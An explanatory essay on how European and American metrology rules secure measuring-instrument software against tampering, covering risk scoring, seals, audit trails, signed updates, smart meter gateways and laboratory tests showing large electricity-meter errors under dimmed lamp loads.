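Attack vector IIN1 covers harm from software outside legal control. An attacker can run that software's normal functions in a way that disturbs the measurement, for example by using so much processor time that the meter misses pulses from its sensor. The attacker can also use the software directly to open and edit a file of readings. WELMEC also includes attacks through the update procedure for non-relevant software, and spoofing, in which a program uses genuine measurement data to imitate the official software.

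The examiner tests for this by running functions of the known non-relevant software and checking that results stay within the maximum permissible error or the critical change value. The examiner then tries to modify, delete or replace assets. A simple program such as a text editor is enough for meters that need ordinary protection, but those that need higher protection require sophisticated tools.

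IIB1 concerns attacks made before the measuring program is running. If a shop scale is built on a PC and can start from any storage stick, someone could start it with another operating system, edit the calibration file and restart it normally. The scale's usual safeguards would not be active during the edit. WELMEC therefore treats every module involved in the start as legally relevant and requires the start to be unambiguous and reproducible. The examiner checks that nobody can interrupt it through the user interface, including through settings in the boot loader or in the BIOS or UEFI, the built-in software that starts a PC. For instruments in the higher risk classes, the manufacturer must protect each module involved, up to the measuring application itself.

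IIC1 concerns the secrets that other protections depend on, such as cryptographic keys, seeds and the starting values for checksums. An attacker who steals the key a sensor uses to authenticate its readings, or plants a key in the instrument, can produce false readings that pass every check. WELMEC includes secrets held only briefly in working memory, and side-channel attacks, which infer a key from signals such as a chip's power consumption or timing.

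The functional checks for IIC1 are narrower than this description. The examiner checks that nobody can retrieve secrets through any interface or with non-relevant software, and that nobody can introduce false ones. A side-channel attack may need neither an interface nor software on the instrument, and the checks WELMEC lists don't include measuring power or timing. An examiner who took the list as complete could approve a meter whose key can be recovered from its power consumption.

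### Risk classes

How thoroughly an examiner checks all this depends on the instrument's risk class. WELMEC defines the classes by rating three factors as low, middle or high, and it uses six of the 27 possible combinations. The second column gives the highest risk score a design may have under the scoring method described below.

| Risk class | Maximum risk score | Protection | Examination | Conformity |
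|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | low | low | low |
| B | 4 | middle | middle | low |
| C | 3 | middle | middle | middle |
| D | 2 | high | middle | middle |
| E | 1 | high | high | middle |
| F | 1 | high | high | high |

At the low level, the manufacturer does not have to provide any particular protection against deliberate changes. Middle protection must withstand deliberate changes made with simple, common tools such as text editors. High protection must also withstand debuggers, hard-disk editors and software development tools.

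At the low level, the examiner runs the instrument's standard functional tests. At the middle level, the examiner also studies the manufacturer's software documentation and may make spot checks. At the high level, the examiner analyzes the software in depth, usually its source code, the human-readable form of the program.

Conformity is the match between the approved type and the meters the manufacturer later sells. At the low level, the meters' software must do what the documentation describes, but its code may differ from the approved type's. The middle level requires identical binary code for the legally relevant software, and the high level requires it for all software. Class F therefore allows no legally non-relevant software.

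Instruments belong to class C unless the relevant documents say otherwise. WELMEC's working groups assign classes to instruments. Water meters, for example, are in C. WELMEC doesn't expect to put any instrument in class A. OIML has a simpler scheme of normal and raised risk. When choosing between them, its committees can consider the value of the goods, the motivation for fraud, whether the instrument is an unattended self-service device, and whether anyone can check the measurement later.

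Only classes E and F require the high level of examination. In class C, the examiner works from the manufacturer's description of the software. OIML forbids hidden or undocumented functions, but an examiner who has not seen the code would struggle to find one. The requirement for identical binary code does not help, because a hidden function in the approved type would also be in every meter that matched it. Class C examination is therefore much better at catching weak designs and later tampering than at catching a dishonest manufacturer.

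The protection level has a similar limit. The definition of middle protection does not require a class C meter to resist debuggers, which are free to download and which many programmers use daily. This is reasonable for a household water meter, where a cheat would gain little, but less reasonable for an instrument whose owner employs programmers and has a strong reason to want a lower reading.

### Listed solutions and custom designs

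After finding some protection for every asset, an examiner must decide whether it is adequate. The manufacturer can make this easy by using an acceptable solution from WELMEC's Guide 7.3, which lists designs that WELMEC already considers sufficient. Each entry states the technical conditions for using the design, and the assets, security properties and attack vectors it covers. WELMEC's software group has in effect done the risk assessment in advance, so the examiner only has to confirm that the manufacturer implemented the design correctly.

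A manufacturer may use its own design instead of a listed solution, but it must then submit a risk assessment that follows the method in Guide 7.6. The notified body then analyses the assessment. The manufacturer chooses who carries it out, though WELMEC strongly recommends a group whose members have different responsibilities, such as design, testing, support and marketing.

A manufacturer, or a notified body with the manufacturer's permission, may ask WELMEC to add to the list a solution that has proved adequate. WELMEC may want a second opinion from other notified bodies before it agrees. It can also withdraw a solution, and must then consider how this affects meters already in use.

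A listed solution is adequate only under its stated conditions. A seal on a housing can protect a cable inside it, but WELMEC points out that it does not secure a wireless link to cloud storage, which an attacker can manipulate without touching the hardware. New technology is therefore likely to need a custom design and a full risk assessment, at least until WELMEC has accepted a few solutions for it.

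For instruments in class D or above, the manufacturer must consider attacks beyond the 13 generic ones. WELMEC gives the example of manipulating the time source that an electricity meter uses for its tariffs.

### How to score an attack

The scoring method comes from ISO/IEC 18045, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The assessor scores an attack in five categories, giving more points for a harder attack.

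| Category | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for less than a day, 1 for less than a week, 2 for less than two weeks, 4 for less than a month, then in steps up to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient user, 6 for an expert, 8 for expertise in several fields |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical |
| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
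| Equipment | 0 for standard tools, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several bespoke tools |

The total gives a probability score. A total of 0 to 9 gives 5, meaning that the attack is very likely. Totals of 10 to 13 give 4, 14 to 19 give 3, 20 to 24 give 2, and anything higher gives 1. The assessor then multiplies by the impact, which is 1 if the attack affects many measurements and ⅓ if the attacker has to repeat it by hand for each one:

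risk = probability score × impact, rounded to a whole number

WELMEC's worked example concerns parameters sent between two components of an instrument. The manufacturer encrypts them with RC5, an older cipher in which sender and receiver share one secret key. An attacker tries to find the key and send false parameters. WELMEC gives 1 point for time, 6 for expertise, 3 for knowledge, 10 for the window of opportunity and 4 for equipment. The total is 24, which gives a probability score of 2. An attacker who has the key can falsify all later parameters, so the impact is 1 and the risk is 2. WELMEC concludes that the design is acceptable in classes B to D.

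The score of 10 points for the window of opportunity looks too high. WELMEC's table gives 10 points only to attacks that need direct access for more than a month and are highly likely to be detected, but WELMEC estimates that this attack takes a few days. With 4 points, the score for moderate access, the total would be 18 and the risk 3, so the design would fail in class D. Two careful assessors could easily disagree about this score.

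Another WELMEC example shows that the class C limit is modest. In it, an instrument protects its data with a checksum that starts from a secret 32-bit value. WELMEC estimates that an expert could write a program to find the right value, out of about 4.3 billion, within a few hours. This attack scores 18 points, so even with an impact of 1 the risk is 3, and the design passes in class C. OIML likewise accepts a secret 32-bit key for pairing components at normal risk, but suggests cryptographic certificates and signatures at raised risk.

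An attack that someone has to repeat for each measurement has an impact factor of one third. The highest probability score is 5, so the attack scores at most 2 after rounding and always passes in classes A to D, however easy it is. This makes some sense for a shop scale, because each false weighing is worth little, but much less where one result decides a great deal, as it would with a legal threshold for a training run.

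### A worked attack tree for a taximeter

Some attacks take several steps or can succeed in more than one way. WELMEC uses attack probability trees for these. The attacker's goal is at the top of the tree, and the branches break it down into simpler steps until each one is easy to score. Esche and colleagues at PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, explained the method for legal metrology in a 2017 paper.

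WELMEC's example is a taximeter that calculates the distance from electrical pulses. A generator at the wheel sends the pulses along a cable, and extra pulses raise the fare. A driver can push a needle into the cable and feed in pulses by hand, or install a different generator or some other device in the line. Both attacks require access to the cable.

WELMEC gives the structure of the tree but no scores for the steps. The scores below are assumptions for a driver who owns the car. Feeding pulses by hand takes some skill, and a passenger may well notice. Finding the cable requires an installation manual. An expert needs a few days to build the device and has to buy the parts.

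| Step or attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get access to the cable | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Feed in pulses by hand | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Build and install a device | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Needle attack: access and feeding | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Device attack: access and installation | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| False fare: either attack | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

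If an attacker needs both steps, the assessor normally takes the higher score in each category. But if the steps need both hardware and software skills, the assessor adds the expertise scores, up to 8, and does the same for equipment, up to 9. If either attack is enough, the assessor takes all five scores from the attack with the smaller total, because a sensible attacker would choose the easier one.

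When an attack combines several tasks, WELMEC takes the highest of their time scores and justifies this by describing the time scale as logarithmic, which is not true for long attacks. Two tasks of just under three months each score 10 points, so the rule gives 10 for the combined attack, but doing them one after the other would take nearly six months, which scores 17. The error is on the cautious side because it makes the combined attack look easier than it is.

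In the taximeter tree, the total at the top is 10, which gives a probability score of 4. The rules for combining steps do not cover impact, which differs between the two attacks. The driver has to repeat the needle attack on every trip, so its impact is ⅓ and its risk is at most 2. The device affects every trip once it is installed, so its impact is 1, and its probability score of 3 gives a risk of 3. The harder attack carries the greater risk, but the top of the tree shows only the points for the easier one. An assessor who applied an impact of ⅓ to the whole tree would pass the taximeter in class D, while one who applied an impact of 1 would get a risk of 4 and reject it even in class C. Assessing each attack separately gives a highest risk of 3, which is just acceptable in class C.

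The tree is more helpful for showing where to improve the design. Both attacks need access to the cable, so a sealed metal conduit around it would hinder both. If the conduit raises the window score for access from 1 to 10, the needle attack rises to 16 points and the device attack to 24. The higher risk then falls to 2, and the taximeter passes in class D. If the assessor gives the conduit only 4 points, the device attack reaches 18, its risk stays at 3, and the taximeter does not pass.

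WELMEC also lets the manufacturer account for the attacker's motivation, following a 2016 proposal by Esche and Thiel. The assessor gives 0 to 3 points each for how little the attacker would gain, how easily suspicion would fall on the attacker, and how severe the punishment would be. The sum, from 0 to 9, becomes the minimum score for both expertise and equipment. The idea is that someone with little to gain will not hire experts or build special tools.

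But some attacks need no experts or tools, and a minimum score makes these look harder than they are. In one of WELMEC's examples, a layman can find a four-digit administrator password in little more than a day by trying all 10,000 combinations. The attack scores 1 point in total, which with an impact of 1 gives a risk of 5. A motivation score of 9 would raise the total to 19 and lower the risk to 3, so the same password would pass in class C. The examiner may ask for more justification if the motivation score seems too high, but WELMEC also tells examiners that "basically, there is no wrong motivation score", provided the manufacturer documents its reasons.

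## Seals, event logs and software updates

WELMEC defines "prevention" as making changes to a meter's software or other assets impossible, "protection" as making them either impossible or detectable, and "securing" as restricting access to people with the right credentials, such as a password. A password alone leaves no trace, so anyone who learns it could alter an electricity meter's calibration factor unnoticed.

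Detecting tampering is a reasonable alternative to preventing it. Technicians need to repair and adjust meters, so a meter that nobody could change would have to be scrapped after its first fault. A meter also spends years in the building of a customer who would gain from a low reading, and no affordable enclosure can withstand that much unsupervised access. Making tampering leave a trace that lasts until the next inspection is cheaper, and it deters people because breaking the seal is punishable by law. The utility can also correct past bills once it knows that someone changed the meter.

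Detecting tampering helps only if someone checks for it while the harm can still be repaired. If someone found signs of tampering with a compute meter only after a developer had released an AI model, it would be too late for any safety checks due before the release.

### Seals and sealed switches

A wire seal runs through the screws of a meter's housing and ends in a small lead or plastic body stamped by an authority or manufacturer. An adhesive seal is a label that tears when someone lifts it. A broken seal of either kind shows that someone has opened the housing, but not who did it, when, or what they changed inside.

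WELMEC's *Acceptable Solutions* (Guide 7.3, 2026) includes a sealed housing for instruments in classes B to D. During type examination, the examiner tries to open the housing without breaking the seal, and to remove the seal without visible damage. Once the meter is in service, WELMEC makes the meter's user responsible for checking the seal periodically, and national law determines what happens if the seal is broken. A utility that reads its meters remotely has little reason to visit them, so a broken seal could go unnoticed for years.

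The installer, which may be the utility, the manufacturer or the owner, adds its own seals, for example over the terminals where the supply cables enter. These seals matter because a customer who can reach the terminals can route current around the meter without touching its software. WELMEC's *Guide for Sealing of Active Electrical Energy Meters and Gas Meters* (2023) offers only advice on them, because they fall under national requirements and outside the Measuring Instruments Directive.

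Seals also fail when someone with the right pliers and a copied stamp replaces a wire seal with one that looks the same. Numbered seals make this harder, but only if the inspector checks the number against a record.

A physical seal can protect a meter's software settings by holding a switch in place. In one of OIML's designs, the memory that holds the calibration factor accepts new values only when a switch enables writing, and a seal holds that switch off. The circuit must prevent anyone from bypassing the switch by short-circuiting its contacts. The switch keeps no record, so the inspector still has to check for a broken seal. The switch has the great advantage that an attacker on a network cannot move it. But an attacker could bypass it by replacing the whole memory chip, so the chip needs a seal as well.

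### Event counters and audit trails

An event counter rises by one each time someone changes a protected setting, and it cannot be reset. In OIML's example, a technician adjusts the settings through a menu. The counter's initial value is marked durably on the instrument, and an inspector later compares it with the value on the display. If the two differ, the meter is treated as unverified, just as if its seal were broken.

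A cheat who cannot reset the counter may try to alter the mark. If a three-digit counter returns to 000 after 999, someone could also make exactly 1,000 changes to arrive back at the marked value. WELMEC therefore requires a mechanism against overflow, and the examiner tries to make the counter overflow. WELMEC does not accept an event counter for settings that users may change themselves, because those changes require a record of the time and the setting.

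An audit trail provides that record, which the instrument shows on command or sends to another device. Under OIML's rules, audit trails and event counters are legally relevant software, and nobody may delete them or replace their contents, even during an update. In WELMEC's accepted design, a software module regularly checks whether someone has altered the trail. If so, it displays a message and disables measurement.

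The audit trail depends on the meter's clock. If someone could set the clock back to a date before the last verification, a new entry would look like one that an inspector had already reviewed. OIML allows automatic clock setting only from an authenticated source of legal time, the time that national law recognises. WELMEC also accepts a timer that only counts upwards, if the certificate explains how to convert its values into days.

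OIML and WELMEC set different minimum contents for a log entry. WELMEC's minimum applies to changes that do not require a new verification, and documents for particular kinds of instrument can add to it.

| Change | OIML's minimum | WELMEC's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Time, parameter, old value, new value and, if applicable, the source of the change | Time and parameter |
| Software | Time, new and previous software identification, success or failure and, if available, who uploaded the software | Time, software identification before and after, and, if available, the source of the new software |

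WELMEC's minimum requirement for parameters provides fairly little detail. An inspector would learn that someone changed a setting on a particular day, but might be unable to find out by how much.

OIML also covers instruments whose software keeps learning while in use. Its example is a neural network with a fixed structure whose weights, the numbers that determine its output, change from time to time. At every change, the instrument calculates and logs a hash of the weights, a short value that identifies them. The full set of weights behind each hash must stay available on request for as long as national law requires. An inspector can then reconstruct how the instrument was calculating on any past date, but would need a separate test to check whether those weights produced accurate measurements.

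### A counter that should read 17

Suppose the value marked on an electricity meter at verification is 17 and the inspector reads 19. There have been two changes, so the meter is unverified. An accuracy test cannot settle what happened, because it covers only the present settings. The audit trail contains these entries:

| Event | Time | Parameter | Old value | New value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
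| 18 | 1 December 2025, 09:14 | Calibration factor | 1.000 | 0.900 | Service menu |
| 19 | 1 March 2026, 09:14 | Calibration factor | 0.900 | 1.000 | Service menu |

Someone made the meter read 10% low for 90 days and then restored the original factor. OIML's minimum does not include the meter's total at each change, so the utility has to take that from its own stored readings. Suppose these show 777 kWh for the period. The true consumption is:

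777 ÷ 0.900 = 863 kWh

The household therefore paid for 86 kWh too little, worth about €26 at €0.30 per kWh.

With the counter alone, the inspector would know of two changes but could not calculate a correction. WELMEC's minimum would add the dates and the parameter that was changed. The calibration factor would be back at its original value by the inspection, so the inspector still would not know the size of the error unless the utility could estimate it from a drop in the household's recorded consumption.

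The log does not identify who made a change either, because a "service menu" entry could come from a technician or from a customer with a leaked password. For instruments with a raised risk, OIML describes a menu that opens only with a personal smart card and a log that records the card's identity. If someone borrowed the card, the log would still point to its owner.

### Checksums and digital signatures

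In OIML's example of detecting software changes, the instrument calculates a checksum of its program and protected parameters each time it starts, and stops if the result differs from a stored value calculated in advance. Where the risk is higher, it uses a cryptographic hash, because it is practically impossible to construct a second program with the same hash. A rewritten program could defeat either check, as it could a displayed checksum, so the stored value and the comparison also need protection.

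A digital signature adds a secret private key, which the sender uses to sign data. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the data and whether they have changed since. OIML describes a component that signs each reading with a key generated and held in a hardware security module, a chip built to keep keys from being read. The instrument shows its public key on its display, and an official can register the key alongside the serial number when verifying the instrument in the field. Without this registration, an attacker could sign false readings with a new key and present the matching public key as the meter's.

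A stolen private key has the same effect, since the attacker's signatures are then genuine. Meters vary in how well they hide their keys. One design that WELMEC accepts scrambles secrets within the program's binary code, and the simple encryption algorithms WELMEC mentions include the Caesar cipher, which shifts every character by a fixed amount. This stops someone who searches the code with a text editor, but hardly anyone who understands programs. A signature also does not protect against a false reading from the meter itself, because the meter signs whatever its measuring software calculates.

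### What must happen after a change

WELMEC's core requirements R2 and R3 cover meters that detect changes instead of preventing them. Under R2, the evidence of an intervention must contain enough information, and the meter must provide it in a comprehensible form for a reasonable period. WELMEC has the examiner check that the evidence stays available for the longest expected time between two inspections. R2 also requires periodic checks and appropriate action if one fails. To test this, the examiner logs in with credentials from the manufacturer, changes a protected asset and observes how the meter responds.

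If someone changes the software or a parameter without express permission, R2 requires the instrument to delete its inscriptions or mark them as invalid, and to deactivate its indications. The instrument must also mark its measurement results as invalid or provide evidence that they are invalid. R3 covers permitted changes that should not lead to a new verification, and it sets the minimum log contents listed in WELMEC's column above.

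The appropriate response to a failed checksum depends on the instrument. A fuel dispenser can refuse the next sale. A heat meter cannot stop without making its total wrong, because the building goes on consuming heat. For such meters, OIML gives the example of repeating the checksum at intervals and, if it fails, displaying an error message or lighting an indicator and writing the time to an error log. A heat meter could also satisfy WELMEC if it kept recording consumption but stopped showing it as a valid reading.

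When the log is full, OIML allows the instrument to respond to a parameter change by either deleting the oldest entry or refusing further changes until someone breaks the seal. WELMEC leaves the choice to the documents for each kind of instrument, but in its own accepted design for an audit trail, the software blocks further actions, which usually means that measurement stops.

If a full event log deletes its oldest entry, a cheat can make one dishonest change and then enough harmless ones to push the record of it out of the log. An event counter kept alongside the log would expose the attack, but not the original change. If an electricity meter stops measuring when its log is full, a customer who could fill the log would receive unmeasured electricity. For utility meters, refusing further changes is the safest of these responses because it preserves both the evidence and the measurement.

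### Verified and traced updates

OIML treats updating the legally relevant software to another approved version as a modification, and reinstalling the same version as a repair. Either may require a new verification, depending on national law. Only versions listed in the certificate may run on a meter. OIML offers two procedures for updates.

In a verified update, the new software takes effect only when someone breaks a physical or electronic seal. The software may arrive over a network, but a person should be at the meter to check that the installation succeeded. Nobody should use the meter for billing again until an authorised person has verified it and renewed its seals. The procedure is safe, but a utility with a million meters would have to send someone to each of them to correct one programming error.

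A traced update needs no new verification afterwards. It must leave the existing parameters alone, so OIML advises against it where an update involves calibration values. Once started, it runs automatically:

1. The meter loads the new software and stores it without activating it.
2. It checks the software's integrity, for example by comparing a hash.
3. It checks that the software comes from the owner of the certificate, normally by means of a digital signature.
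4. It installs the software, records the update in the audit trail and activates the new version.

If the software fails a check, the meter keeps the old version or stops measuring until a new download succeeds. The meter logs every attempt, including failures. The update must preserve the existing audit trail and event counter, and any protection that the meter switched off must come back on immediately, whether or not the update succeeds. Some countries require the owner's consent, so meters there need a button or similar control for giving it.

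In WELMEC's accepted design for traced updates, the meter cannot measure during the update, so a water meter has at most one minute for the installation unless the manufacturer takes other measures, such as installing when consumption is low. The design also limits the number of attempts within a given period. Since every failed attempt takes up log space, this helps prevent an attacker from filling the log by repeatedly sending faulty files. The meter must not carry out an update that would delete earlier evidence.

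A manufacturer can also split the software into updatable modules and fixed modules that manage the updates. A fixed module gives inspectors a stable basis for trusting the log, but the manufacturer cannot repair a security flaw in that module over the network.

The signature in step 3 shows where the software came from, not whether anybody approved it. The manufacturer usually owns the certificate and holds the signing key, so it could sign and distribute a version that no notified body had examined. The log would contain that version's identification, and an inspector could notice, perhaps years later, that it was missing from the certificate. According to OIML, a trustworthy institution, such as an authority that issues certificates, can also sign the software. If meters accepted only software with that signature, an unapproved version would never start. But the authority would then have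 to sign every urgent correction, which would probably slow security updates.

### Verification without a visit

Remote verification lets an authority check a meter over a secure connection. The authority's computer sends commands to a protected interface, the meter runs checks on itself, and the computer compares the results with reference values. OIML requires every remote verification to establish the meter's identity and integrity.

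To verify a meter's identity, the authority sends it a random number, which the meter signs with its private key. The authority checks the signature with the public key on record. Using a new random number each time prevents an impostor from replaying an old signature.

OIML's example for integrity also starts with a random number. The meter calculates a checksum over its program code together with that number, and the authority compares the result with the expected value. Chips can use a similar exchange, called remote attestation. A known weakness of software-only checks is that a modified program can keep a clean copy of the original code in spare memory and calculate the checksum over that copy. Independent hardware that measures the code before it starts makes this much harder. OIML describes such hardware, a trusted platform module, as a way to protect start-up.

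The authority can also retrieve the audit trail, the parameters and the software identification. OIML wants the authority to check the trail first, to ensure that the correct software is running and producing the responses. The meter calculates its integrity value immediately before sending it, and the checks must not disturb a measurement in progress. Afterwards the meter stores the date and the identity of the verifying authority.

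Accuracy is harder to check remotely, because a test needs a known quantity to measure. OIML gives the example of a scale that can place a built-in weight on its own sensor. A flow meter can run a diagnostic for dirt and ageing. To test the computer in a measuring system, the authority can feed it simulated sensor data and compare the result with the correct one, but this does not test the sensor.

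Under OIML's scheme, a remote check can fully replace a visit only if it covers every requirement, including correct installation, an undamaged display and intact hardware seals. Few household meters can report on all of these, so remote verification is more likely to make visits shorter or rarer than to end them. National law may also rule it out.

### The American sealing categories

In the United States, Handbook 44 classifies sealing by how people can access an instrument's settings. NIST (2026) describes audit trails as "an alternative to lead and wire seals". It distinguishes three categories of sealing and two types of parameter that need it: calibration parameters, which adjust accuracy, and configuration parameters, such as the choice of unit.

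| Category | How someone can change the settings | Required seal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only at the device | A physical seal, or two event counters, one for each type of parameter |
| 2 | Remotely, but only after someone enables access with hardware at the device | A physical seal or two event counters on that hardware |
| 3 | Remotely, with no control on access or only a software control such as a password | An event logger, which is a form of audit trail |

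This division of instruments is sensible because a wire seal can reveal physical access but not a change made over a network. The European guides have no equivalent categories, but examiners using them consider each route of attack, which leads to a similar result.

The National Conference on Weights and Measures' *Review of Block 3 Items Category 3 Method of Sealing Paragraphs* (2026) compares the Category 3 rules for different instruments. The event logger must have a counter from 000 to 999 and record the parameter, the date and time, and the new value. It need not record the old value, so an inspector has to find that in an earlier entry. The logger must be able to hold ten records for each sealable parameter, up to 1,000 in total. A fuel dispenser with 20 such parameters therefore needs space for 200 records.

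The rules on how an inspector sees the log differ by device. Fuel dispensers must make it available during the inspection, on paper or electronically. Most other measuring devices must be able to provide a printed copy on demand. Vehicle chargers have their own code in NIST's *Electric Vehicle Fueling Systems* (2026), under which the log "may be provided electronically" instead of on paper.

In September 2025, the Measuring Sector, a technical group that advises on type evaluation, proposed wording similar to the charger rule for most of these devices. NIST's Office of Weights and Measures objected that the word "may" could make the log optional, and asked how an inspector would then verify the seal. Its counter-proposal, in NCWM's review of January 2026, would require every device to make the log available at the time of inspection, in either form. The Office has the better argument, because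 an operator who delivers an unsigned log a week after the inspection could have edited it in the meantime.

### Signed readings from German vehicle chargers

After charging a car, a driver often receives the bill weeks later from a company that does not own the charger. By then the meter displays someone else's session, so the driver cannot check the bill against it. A wire seal on the meter cannot protect the figures as they pass through the computers of two or three companies.

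German measurement law requires that customers have a simple way to check a bill against the measured values. Many charging operators meet this requirement with digital signatures. The meter, or a secure module connected to it, records the readings and times at the start and end of a session with an identifier for the customer, then signs the record with its private key. The operator sends the record with the bill, and the driver can open it in free "transparency software" that checks the signature against the charger's public key, usually printed on the charger itself. The check fails if anyone has altered a reading since it was signed. Other operators store the readings at the charger, where the customer can look them up later. Brazil has also applied digital signatures to fuel dispensers.

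The signature protects only the path from the meter to the bill, so the meter itself still needs an approved design and a seal. Iskra's *Certifikat o EU pregledu tipa merila*, an EU-type examination certificate for a meter used in chargers, indicates what that seal protects. The meter keeps its calibration constants in a memory chip and has no potentiometers (adjustable resistors). Its display includes the energy and duration of the current charge and a transaction number.

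A valid signature on one record does not show whether other records are missing. If an operator billed a driver for a session but withheld the signed data, the driver would know it was missing. But an operator could hide sessions from a tax authority by sending only the records it chose, each with a valid signature. Consecutive numbers inside the signed records would expose the gap.

German national law still governs these systems, and the 2026 amendment to the Measuring Instruments Directive will replace it only gradually. Signed records are an obvious way to meet the amendment's conditions for sending results to a driver's own device, so German manufacturers may not have to change much.

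### The smart meter gateway

Germany uses a separate device, the smart meter gateway, to connect household electricity meters to outside networks. The gateway collects readings from one or more meters, stores them, and sends them encrypted and signed to the companies entitled to receive them. A security module inside it, similar to the chip on a bank card, holds the cryptographic keys.

The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) sets the security requirements under the German Metering Point Operation Act. BSI's *Overview of protection profiles and technical guidelines* lists a protection profile for the gateway, another for its security module, and a technical guideline on how the parts work together. A protection profile is a standard set of security requirements for one kind of product, written under the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating IT security. A laboratory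 tests each gateway model against its protection profile before BSI certifies it.

BSI's *Protection Profile for the Gateway of a Smart Metering System* (2014) set the level at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5, and the current version has kept it. EAL4 is the fourth of seven levels of evaluation thoroughness. AVA_VAN.5 is the highest level of vulnerability analysis, requiring resistance to attackers with high skill and resources. WELMEC borrowed the scoring method for its risk assessments from the one Common Criteria laboratories use, so the gateway and meter requirements can be compared. On the general scale, every attack that succeeds against an AVA_VAN.5 product must score at least 25 points. A class C meter can pass even if a 14-point attack succeeds against it and affects many measurements. The gateway therefore has to be considerably harder to attack than an ordinary approved meter.

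Version 2.0 of the profile is now current. Its certificate is dated 19 December 2024 and is valid until 18 December 2034 (BSI, *Protection Profile for the Gateway of a Smart Metering System*, 2024). Gateways are also moving to the EUCC, an EU-wide certification scheme based on the Common Criteria (BSI, 2026). The manufacturer EFR (2026) reports that its SGH-S was the first gateway in Germany certified under the scheme. EFR handed one of the devices to the municipal utility in Norderstedt, which put it into operation, on 14 April 2026.

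The gateway's security certificate does not cover the accuracy of the meters connected to it. If someone lowers the calibration factor of an electricity meter by 10%, the gateway will encrypt, sign and deliver readings that are 10% too low. The utility would have to detect the change from the meter's own seal or event log, or from an unexplained fall in recorded consumption.

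## Laboratory tests of approved electricity meters

Type tests expose an electricity meter to a fixed list of conditions, mostly one at a time. The list did not include the abrupt current pulses that a dimmer and energy-saving lamps can produce when researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands tested meters with them. In their main experiment, five of the nine meters registered about six to seven times the electricity used, and two registered almost a third too little.

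*Static Energy Meter Errors Caused by Conducted Electromagnetic Interference* (Leferink, Keyer and Melentjev, 2016) describes the complaints that led to the research. Customers' bills had risen after electronic meters replaced their old ones, and utilities replied that the old meters had worn out and had been undercharging for years. The researchers also knew of two neighbouring farmers with the same solar installation, one of whom seemed to generate only 40% as much energy as the other on sunny days. The electronic drives of the fans in a barn were disturbing the meter, and replacing the drives solved the problem.

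A Dutch customer who doubts a meter's accuracy can have it recalibrated, but must pay if the meter passes. The recalibration uses a clean 50 Hz sine wave and a simple load, so it cannot reveal a fault that appears only with distorted current.

### The Twente experiments

The team first tested several single-phase meters with resistors, lamps, a dimmer and a motor drive, and added distorted voltages and interference at up to 150 kHz. Every meter stayed within its specification, which on its own would have suggested that the complaints were unfounded.

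It then connected four three-phase meters in series with a reference meter, a traditional Ferraris meter with a rotating disc. The loads were an electric heater, compact fluorescent lamps and LED lamps, all behind a dimmer that blocks the first part of each half-cycle of the mains and then switches on abruptly. At a setting of 135°, the dimmer blocks the first three quarters of each 180° half-cycle. At that setting, one meter read up to 265% too high, another up to 276% too high, and a third up to 46% too low. The fourth stayed within about 10% of the reference.

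The main experiment lasted six months, and each test ran for at least a week. Nine meters made between 2004 and 2014 shared one circuit with a Ferraris meter on the laboratory's ordinary mains supply. The team considered the nine meters representative of those installed in the Netherlands. The table gives their deviations with 30 fluorescent and 20 LED lamps on the dimmer.

| Year made | Current sensor | Dimmer at 90° | Dimmer at 135° | 135°, repeated |
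|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Rogowski coil | +64% | +574% | +581% |
| 2007 | Rogowski coil | +60% | +563% | +569% |
| 2009 | Rogowski coil | +61% | +575% | +582% |
| 2013 | Rogowski coil | +60% | +559% | +566% |
| 2013 | Rogowski coil | +28% | +480% | +475% |
| 2014 | Hall sensor | −28% | −32% | −32% |
| 2014 | probably Hall sensor | −25% | −31% | −31% |
| 2004 | probably shunt resistor | 0% | −5% | −6% |
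| 2011 | shunt resistor | +1% | 0% | 0% |

All nine meters stayed within 3% when the same lamps ran without a dimmer, or when the only load was an 1,800-watt heater. A Ferraris meter is not a precision instrument, but its errors cannot explain these results, because all the meters measured the same current at the same time and one registered ten times as much as another.

A simple correction factor would not fix the bills either. Two of the Rogowski meters had also been tested in the first series, where an amplifier supplied the voltage. With the same lamps and the dimmer at 90°, they read about 50% low on the amplifier and about 60% high on the mains.

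### How a steep pulse misleads the sensor

An electronic meter multiplies voltage by current many times per cycle and adds up the products. The approved designs differed in their current sensors. A shunt is a small resistor with a voltage across it proportional to the current. A Hall sensor responds to the magnetic field around the conductor. A Rogowski coil is a coil of wire around the conductor. Its output is proportional to how fast the current changes, so the meter has to integrate that output to recover the current.

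This makes steepness important. For an 80-ampere meter, the lowest rating in the experiments, a clean 50 Hz current at full load changes by at most:

2π × 50 × 80 × √2 ≈ 35,500 amperes per second, or 0.036 amperes per microsecond

With the dimmer at 135°, the lamp current rose by 1.1 amperes per microsecond, about 30 times as fast, although its peak was below the meter's maximum. Leferink and colleagues think this probably saturated the input electronics, meaning that an amplifier reached its highest output and cut off anything larger. They could not confirm this because the manufacturers had not published documentation of the circuits.

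A simplified reconstruction shows how saturation could produce such large errors. Suppose the amplifier cuts off the steep rise of a pulse but follows its slower fall correctly. The integrator then adds too little during the rise and subtracts the full amount during the fall, so it still indicates a negative current after the real current has stopped. With the dimmer at 135°, the mains voltage is negative for three quarters of the time until the next pulse, and the meter counts a negative current multiplied by a negative voltage as consumption. At 90°, the positive and negative parts roughly cancel, which fits the much smaller errors at that setting.

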